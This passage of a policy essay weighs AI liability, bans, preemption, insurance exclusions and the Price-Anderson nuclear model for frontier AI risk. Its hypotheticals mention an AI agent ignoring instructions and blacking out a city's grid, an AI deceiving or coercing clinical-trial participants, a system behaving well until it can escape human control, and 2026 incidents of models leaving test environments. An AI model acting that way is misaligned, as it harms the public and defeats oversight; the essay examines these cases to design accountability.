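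The hardest part of drafting the ban is defining what it covers. If it covers only finished superintelligence, the government may act too late to prevent the harm, but extending it to early signs may catch ordinary products. The magazine Reason raised the second concern in November 2026, writing in a headline that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". The statute itself also needs to define superintelligence, because federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for fraud detection software.

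Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. This ban is easier to connect to a specific danger, but companies already use AI in much of their research. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so Congress would have to decide whether to ban current work or only work that goes further. The EU has found it simpler to ban particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, because an inspector can recognize a use more easily than a level of intelligence.

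A ban also gives up every benefit of the systems it covers. A ban is easiest to defend for catastrophes so large that no plausible benefit could justify them, such as a permanent loss of control. It is a poor tool for the model in the filter example, because a regulator could make that model much safer without taking it off the market. Zero tolerance also does not eliminate risk, because a developer could break the law or work in a country without a ban.

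### What Washington could override

A federal statute could override, or preempt, the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to propose legislation preempting them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them.

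Congress could preempt the state laws without weakening protection by replacing them with a stricter national duty. But if it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act and enacted only the White House Accord's four layers, the replacement would lack a definition of catastrophic harm, which both state laws at least provide.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Critics of these duties worry that companies unsure what the law requires may delay useful models or spend money on paperwork that protects nobody. Vague rules can also burden cautious companies more than reckless ones, because a cautious company will do more than the law requires while a reckless one will rely on the most lenient reading. For moderate risks, where a developer may already be too careful about releases, a vague ban could make the public worse off.

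Supporters answer that the laws cover only a few very large companies. If complying with SB 53 took ten employees at $500,000 each, the cost would be 1 percent of revenue for the smallest developer subject to the law's main duties. Supporters can also point out that doctors, drivers and factory owners all have duties of reasonable care. This is a good answer to concerns about paperwork but a weaker one to concerns about delay, because a hospital that waits six months for a better diagnostic model loses something even if the developer can easily afford the delay.

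A second worry is that companies will define reasonable care by their own habits. If no developer uses the $3 million filter, each can cite the others as proof that a careful company doesn't need it. If companies are racing each other, the usual level of care could fall over time, and their clauses about competitors already allow this. The European draft's "state of the art" wording carries some of the same risk.

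Courts can hold a company responsible even if it followed industry custom. In a 1932 case, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges, and the owner argued that hardly any tugs carried radios. Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. SB 1047 similarly treated other developers' practices as relevant but not conclusive. Custom can also help raise standards if a court compares companies with the best practice instead of the average, since SaferAI's scores suggest that even the leading company could improve a lot by copying its peers.

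The most serious objection is that a duty with no numerical risk limit leaves a court to choose one after people have died. A jury that has heard about 10,000 deaths may find it hard to believe that a 1 in 100,000 chance was reasonable, while a developer deciding on a release has no earlier verdict to guide it. Courts can refine the standard for ordinary products over hundreds of small cases, but catastrophes are too rare for that, and the first one might bankrupt the company before it could pay damages.

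Supporters reply that a duty also affects conduct before harm occurs. Executives who may have to defend a decision in court have a reason to record the risk and ask for a second opinion, and an attorney general with the right powers can ask a judge to block a release. These are advantages over a duty to publish, but neither gives the judge a standard for deciding how much risk is too much.

An AI statute could combine a general duty with a numerical limit, as American nuclear regulation does. It could ban unreasonable risk and require a regulator to define that risk with numbers and tests, and to revise them as the evidence improved. Developers would know the limit before a release, and a court would mainly have to decide whether they had stayed within it.

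## Liability and insurance as ways to make the organization bear the loss

Unlike a regulator's limit, liability law lets the organization choose how much risk to accept, but makes it pay for the harm that follows. If a developer had to compensate everyone its model hurt, even executives who cared only about profit would want to buy safeguards. In the earlier spending model, liability raises the loss that the firm counts.

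This works only if a court will hold the firm responsible and the firm can pay.

### Negligence and strict liability

Victims who sue for negligence have to prove that someone took less than reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and the law professor Gabriel Weil wants them to treat frontier AI development the same way.

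Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, illustrates the limits of negligence law with a driver who runs someone over. A court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects a court to treat an AI developer similarly, asking whether it ran the usual tests and added the usual filters. The court probably wouldn't consider whether the developer should have released a poorly understood model at all.

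In the earlier example of the $20 million filter, a developer that leaves the filter out is probably not negligent, so it owes the victims nothing. Under strict liability, it would still leave the filter out, but it would have to count the model's full $10 million a year of expected harm as its own cost. If the model earned a profit of only $6 million a year, the developer would withdraw it.

Strict liability also encourages research. If the developer's engineers could invent a version of the filter that cost $5 million, the company would have a reason to pay for the work. It would have much less reason under negligence, since a court is unlikely to fault a company for not using a safeguard that nobody has invented.

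### The rules in force in late 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on liability for AI, so American victims rely mostly on state negligence and product liability law, which courts developed for other products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give victims no new right to sue.

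The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product, and will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable without fault if a defect kills or injures someone or damages their property, even if the victim is not a customer. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

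The directive is still narrower than the rule for dynamite. Victims must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could matter a lot for frontier models, because people often learn what a model can do only after its release.

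### When the firm cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes, and liability does not deter it from causing the part it can't pay for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) explains that such a company may take too little care and may also do things it should not do at all. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only $100 million.

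Shavell also found that negligence can produce more care than strict liability when a company is judgment-proof. Suppose a developer worth $40 billion has a model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $3 million filter would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the filter lowers the developer's expected payments from $4 million to $2 million, which saves less than the filter costs. Under negligence, buying the filter frees the developer from liability and saves the full $4 million, so the developer buys it. Strict liability is therefore not always better, though negligence has this advantage only for precautions that a court knows to demand.

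Shavell discusses several remedies, each with a flaw:

- **Minimum assets.** A government can require a company to own enough to pay for an accident. This shuts out companies that could afford the expected loss but not the worst case. For a $10 trillion AI disaster, it would shut out everyone.
- **Compulsory insurance.** The premium makes the company pay for harm beyond its own assets. If the insurer can see how careful the company is, it can charge careless companies more. If it can't, the company has less reason to be careful, because its own assets are no longer at stake.
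- **Rules set beforehand.** A regulator can require particular safeguards whatever the company is worth. But a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it may still take on too many risky projects, and the regulator has to know which safeguards to require.
- **Liability for other people.** Courts can make a parent company or shareholders pay, and the state can imprison executives who have little money to lose. Trials and prisons are expensive, and the other people may have too little money as well.

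*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory cover helps most where insurers can observe how much care a company takes. An insurer can check whether a plant has sprinklers more easily than whether its staff are well trained. AI developers' precautions probably also include some that are easy to check and some that are hard. An outsider can test a filter, but it is harder to judge whether researchers felt free to report a worrying result.

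### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic supported holding a company liable after an actual catastrophe if its safety protocol had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards. Weil objects that best practices might not be good enough, and that nobody could collect the damages after the worst disasters. He proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of those disasters earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger.

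Suppose an AI agent managing part of a power grid ignores its instructions and blacks out a city, causing $100 million of damage. Experts persuade the court that an accident of this kind had one chance in a thousand of spreading across the country and causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the developer could pay almost none of the damages from such a disaster, the uncollectable expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. The court adds this amount as punitive damages to the $100 million for the blackout, for a total of $1.1 billion.

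If the court did this every time, the developer would pay about $1 trillion over a thousand such accidents, roughly the cost of the one disaster expected among them. The developer could afford each payment, and it would know about this liability before deciding how much to spend on safety.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives a similar example. An AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives an extra $20 million.

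A court would need to check what the probability measures. Weil's 0.2 percent is the risk from the whole deployment. If the deployment had only a 1 in 10 chance of producing a lawsuit like this one, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of the $2 billion, so the court would have to award $20 billion to make the developer account for the full risk. The power grid example doesn't need this correction, because its probability is the chance that this kind of accident becomes a disaster.

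Weil acknowledges large legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove in these cases. He argues that state courts or legislatures could change that requirement. The constitutional limits are harder to change. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process, and Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. The Court had upheld an award more than 500 times the actual damages in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more. But in 2007 it said that courts may count only potential harm to the plaintiff, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to have the company pay the extra sum to the state as a civil penalty.

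Another criticism is that a jury can't estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that every policy for reducing catastrophic risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers regulation because it seems to need no estimate. But a regulator can revise a poor estimate next year, while a jury's error could cost a company billions of dollars or let it keep a dangerous model on sale.

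Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. According to Weil, they worried that strict liability would hinder innovation, that legal doctrine would change too slowly, and that some developers would ignore the risk of lawsuits. Weil replies that legislation could settle the rules early, and that compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker and make developers pay from the day they deploy a model.

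Weil answers the innovation argument by saying that a developer should slow down when its expected harm is about as large as its benefits. But much of the benefit goes to other people. If a developer keeps 2 percent of its model's benefits and pays for all the harm, it will release the model only when the benefits are more than 50 times the harm. Weil would use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward the benefits separately. That could work in principle, but a government would have to estimate the benefits of each kind of AI as well as the risks.

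### When there are too few warnings

Weil's proposal depends on accidents that are small enough for a company to pay for and common enough to reveal the larger risk. He calculates that if there are 1,000 of these "warning shots" for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a company can insure. If there are only 10, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe only 10 times larger.

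Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. On his estimate, 1,000 warning shots would be enough for a $20 trillion catastrophe, but 10 would be enough only for a $200 billion one. A company with large assets of its own could pay more than its insurance covers, so the same number of warning shots would be enough for a larger catastrophe.

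The worst dangers may come with few warnings. Weil himself describes a system that behaves well until it has the chance to escape human control, which would lead to no lawsuits beforehand. But the 2026 incidents in which models got out of their test environments suggest that at least some dangerous systems do show warning signs, and large punitive damages would encourage victims to sue even if their own losses were small.

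A developer could also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it could stop its agents from accessing city power grids but leave the flaw that made them ignore instructions. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the potential catastrophe, so that a company saves the most by fixing their common cause. A court would have to understand the cause of the failure well enough to judge that connection.

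### What insurers price and what they exclude

An insurer can limit the risk a dangerous company poses by charging it more, inspecting it, demanding changes or refusing to cover it. If the law forbids a developer to deploy a model without insurance, refusal keeps the model off the market. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that insurers benefit commercially from reducing risk because they can offer cheaper policies and face fewer claims.

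But an insurer also counts only part of the loss. Suppose a developer buys $300 million of catastrophe cover, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $30,000. Safety work that cut the risk a hundredfold would save the insurer less than $30,000 a year.

The actual premium would probably be much higher, because insurers don't know the probability. Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for this policy. The developer could save a lot of money by providing evidence that its model is safe. But once the insurer believed that the yearly chance was 1 in 10,000, it would have little reason to ask for a lower one.

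Insurers lack reliable records of AI losses and fear that the costs could be extremely high, according to EconoFact, a site where economists explain public policy. One response is to estimate losses from hypothetical disasters. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying the US terrorism insurance program, which requires insurers to calculate each year what specified attacks would cost them. This would show how much insurers could lose in an AI disaster, but it would be less useful for estimating how likely one is.

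Many insurers are leaving AI out of their policies. The data company Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions with a January 2026 edition date. According to Carrier Management (2026), one removes generative AI from both main parts of a business's general liability cover, the first for bodily injury and property damage and the second for harms such as defamation. Another removes it only from the second part, and the third excludes injury and damage involving generative AI in a company's products and finished work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI that includes any trained model able to create text, images, audio, video or code.

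The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the managers of employee benefit plans. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests.

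Approval of the exclusions doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. In an article that Carrier Management republished in July 2026, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions told the trade publication Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG said it had no plans to use its own. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that by November Erin Kenneally was saying that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Kenneally has an interest in the subject because her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, but the regulatory filings are consistent with her claim.

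The new AI exclusions will probably change everyday cases more than catastrophes. Trout expects that existing policies already exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Excluding AI may make some companies more careful. A hospital that has to pay for its AI's mistakes, for example, has a stronger reason to choose a safer model. But patients are worse off if the hospital can't pay.

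A frontier developer's insurance has already fallen short on a loss far smaller than a catastrophe would cause. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. If each life is valued at $10 million, $1.5 billion equals the value of 150 lives.

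### The nuclear precedent

In 1957, Congress dealt with a similar problem by passing the Price-Anderson Act. Private companies didn't want to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers couldn't cover the worst accidents. The Act requires operators to arrange compensation in advance and limits their liability.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. The first is $500 million in private insurance for each site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute, wherever the accident happened. They owe up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge, in installments of no more than $24.7 million a year. Together, the layers provide about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor. Above that, Congress decides whether to provide more, and the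 Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

| Damage to the public | Paid by the site's insurance | Paid by all reactor owners | Left to Congress or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $83.7 billion |
| $10 trillion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | About $9.98 trillion |

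No American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the largest payments, about $71 million according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. After a severe release, operators must waive most of their legal defenses, so victims can be paid without a long dispute over negligence.

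The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit on liability for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares operators the full cost of their worst accidents, while supporters value the certainty that money will be available.

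Weil opposes this model for AI, arguing that its liability cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing a catastrophe, because it removes the developer's responsibility for the largest losses. Nuclear regulators can partly make up for that, since they know how to make plants safe and set separate safety goals. Nobody yet has an equivalent set of rules for AI. A company worth $1 trillion couldn't pay most of a $10 trillion loss even without a cap, so for the very largest disasters the cap changes less than Weil's objection suggests. But lowering the company's maximum loss from $1 trillion to $16 billion would still remove most of its financial reason to be careful.

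### Pools, bonds and compulsory cover for AI

Trout favors requiring only the few developers at the frontier to buy at least $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, with no exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons. They could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout thinks it would be worse to make many companies buy about $100 million of general AI cover, with exclusions, because large developers could then use captives and no outsider would examine the risk.

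Trout expects the insurance market to fail for coverage much beyond $500 million, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers refused. Nuclear operators have a mutual that covers damage to their own sites and an insurance pool that covers their liability to the public. The pool employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants. Trout regards specialized insurers like these as the best at preventing losses.

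A mutual insurer would give developers a reason to watch one another. If five developers shared every loss equally, each would pay a fifth of the cost of a rival's recklessness and would want the power to inspect the rival. But each would also pay only a fifth of the cost of its own recklessness, so it would have less reason to be careful. The arrangement therefore depends on inspections and on higher premiums for dangerous members. The mutual's inspectors would have to keep each member's secrets from the others.

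Insurance of $2 billion would hardly change how much a company as rich as Google could lose. Trout agrees that insurers would do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest companies. He expects them to help more by correcting overconfidence, paying for safety research that all developers can use, and resisting the race for customers. Those benefits are plausible, but they depend more on the insurer's independence and skill than on the size of the policy.

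Other proposals put more of the loss on the government. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) recommends a database of AI incidents and a federal backstop, introduced in stages and modeled on the Price-Anderson nuclear law. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses that law as a model. Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. A backstop might do that and help victims, but it would encourage risk-taking unless the government charged dangerous developers more. Trout has suggested that the government could insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge premiums based on risk, which would act as a tax on the danger.

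AI Frontiers also mentions catastrophe bonds. An issuer could sell $1 billion of bonds whose buyers lose their money if, for instance, an attack using AI kills 1,000 people within three years. The issuer sets the money aside at the start, so it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. The interest investors demand also gives the public an estimate of the risk, made by people who would lose money if they underestimated it. But that estimate would be too coarse to compare AI with the risk limits used in other industries. Lowering the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million reduces the expected loss on a $1 billion bond by less than $100,000 a year, and investors' doubts about an unfamiliar product could easily change the interest by more than that.

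### Losses that no court can charge for

Liability becomes less effective as harm grows beyond what a developer and its insurers can pay. Punitive damages and insurance can make the developer take more of the potential loss into account, but only for dangers that somebody can detect and price before the disaster.

Liability also fails when nobody can trace the harm, as in the earlier example of a pathogen made with help from several sources. Weil describes a longer chain of causes in which Meta releases a model that anyone can download, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system causes harm. Meta's release contributed to that harm, but no court would plausibly make Meta pay. When the source is unclear, courts could divide damages among developers by market share, as some American courts have done with medicines, but a careful developer would then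 pay for its rivals' carelessness.

Delay weakens the deterrent even when victims can prove their case. The last lawsuits over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. An executive who expects to leave within five years may not worry much about an award that her successors will pay. A company can also move to a country with weaker liability rules, or keep too few assets in the victims' country for a court to seize. If a government takes over AI development, sovereign immunity may block lawsuits, and officials would probably respond less to financial penalties than a company would.

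Nobody could sue after human extinction or a disaster that destroyed the courts. The punitive damages Weil proposes could still affect a developer's decisions beforehand if smaller accidents revealed the danger. If such accidents turn out to be rare, he suggests requiring a regulator to approve a system before its release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.
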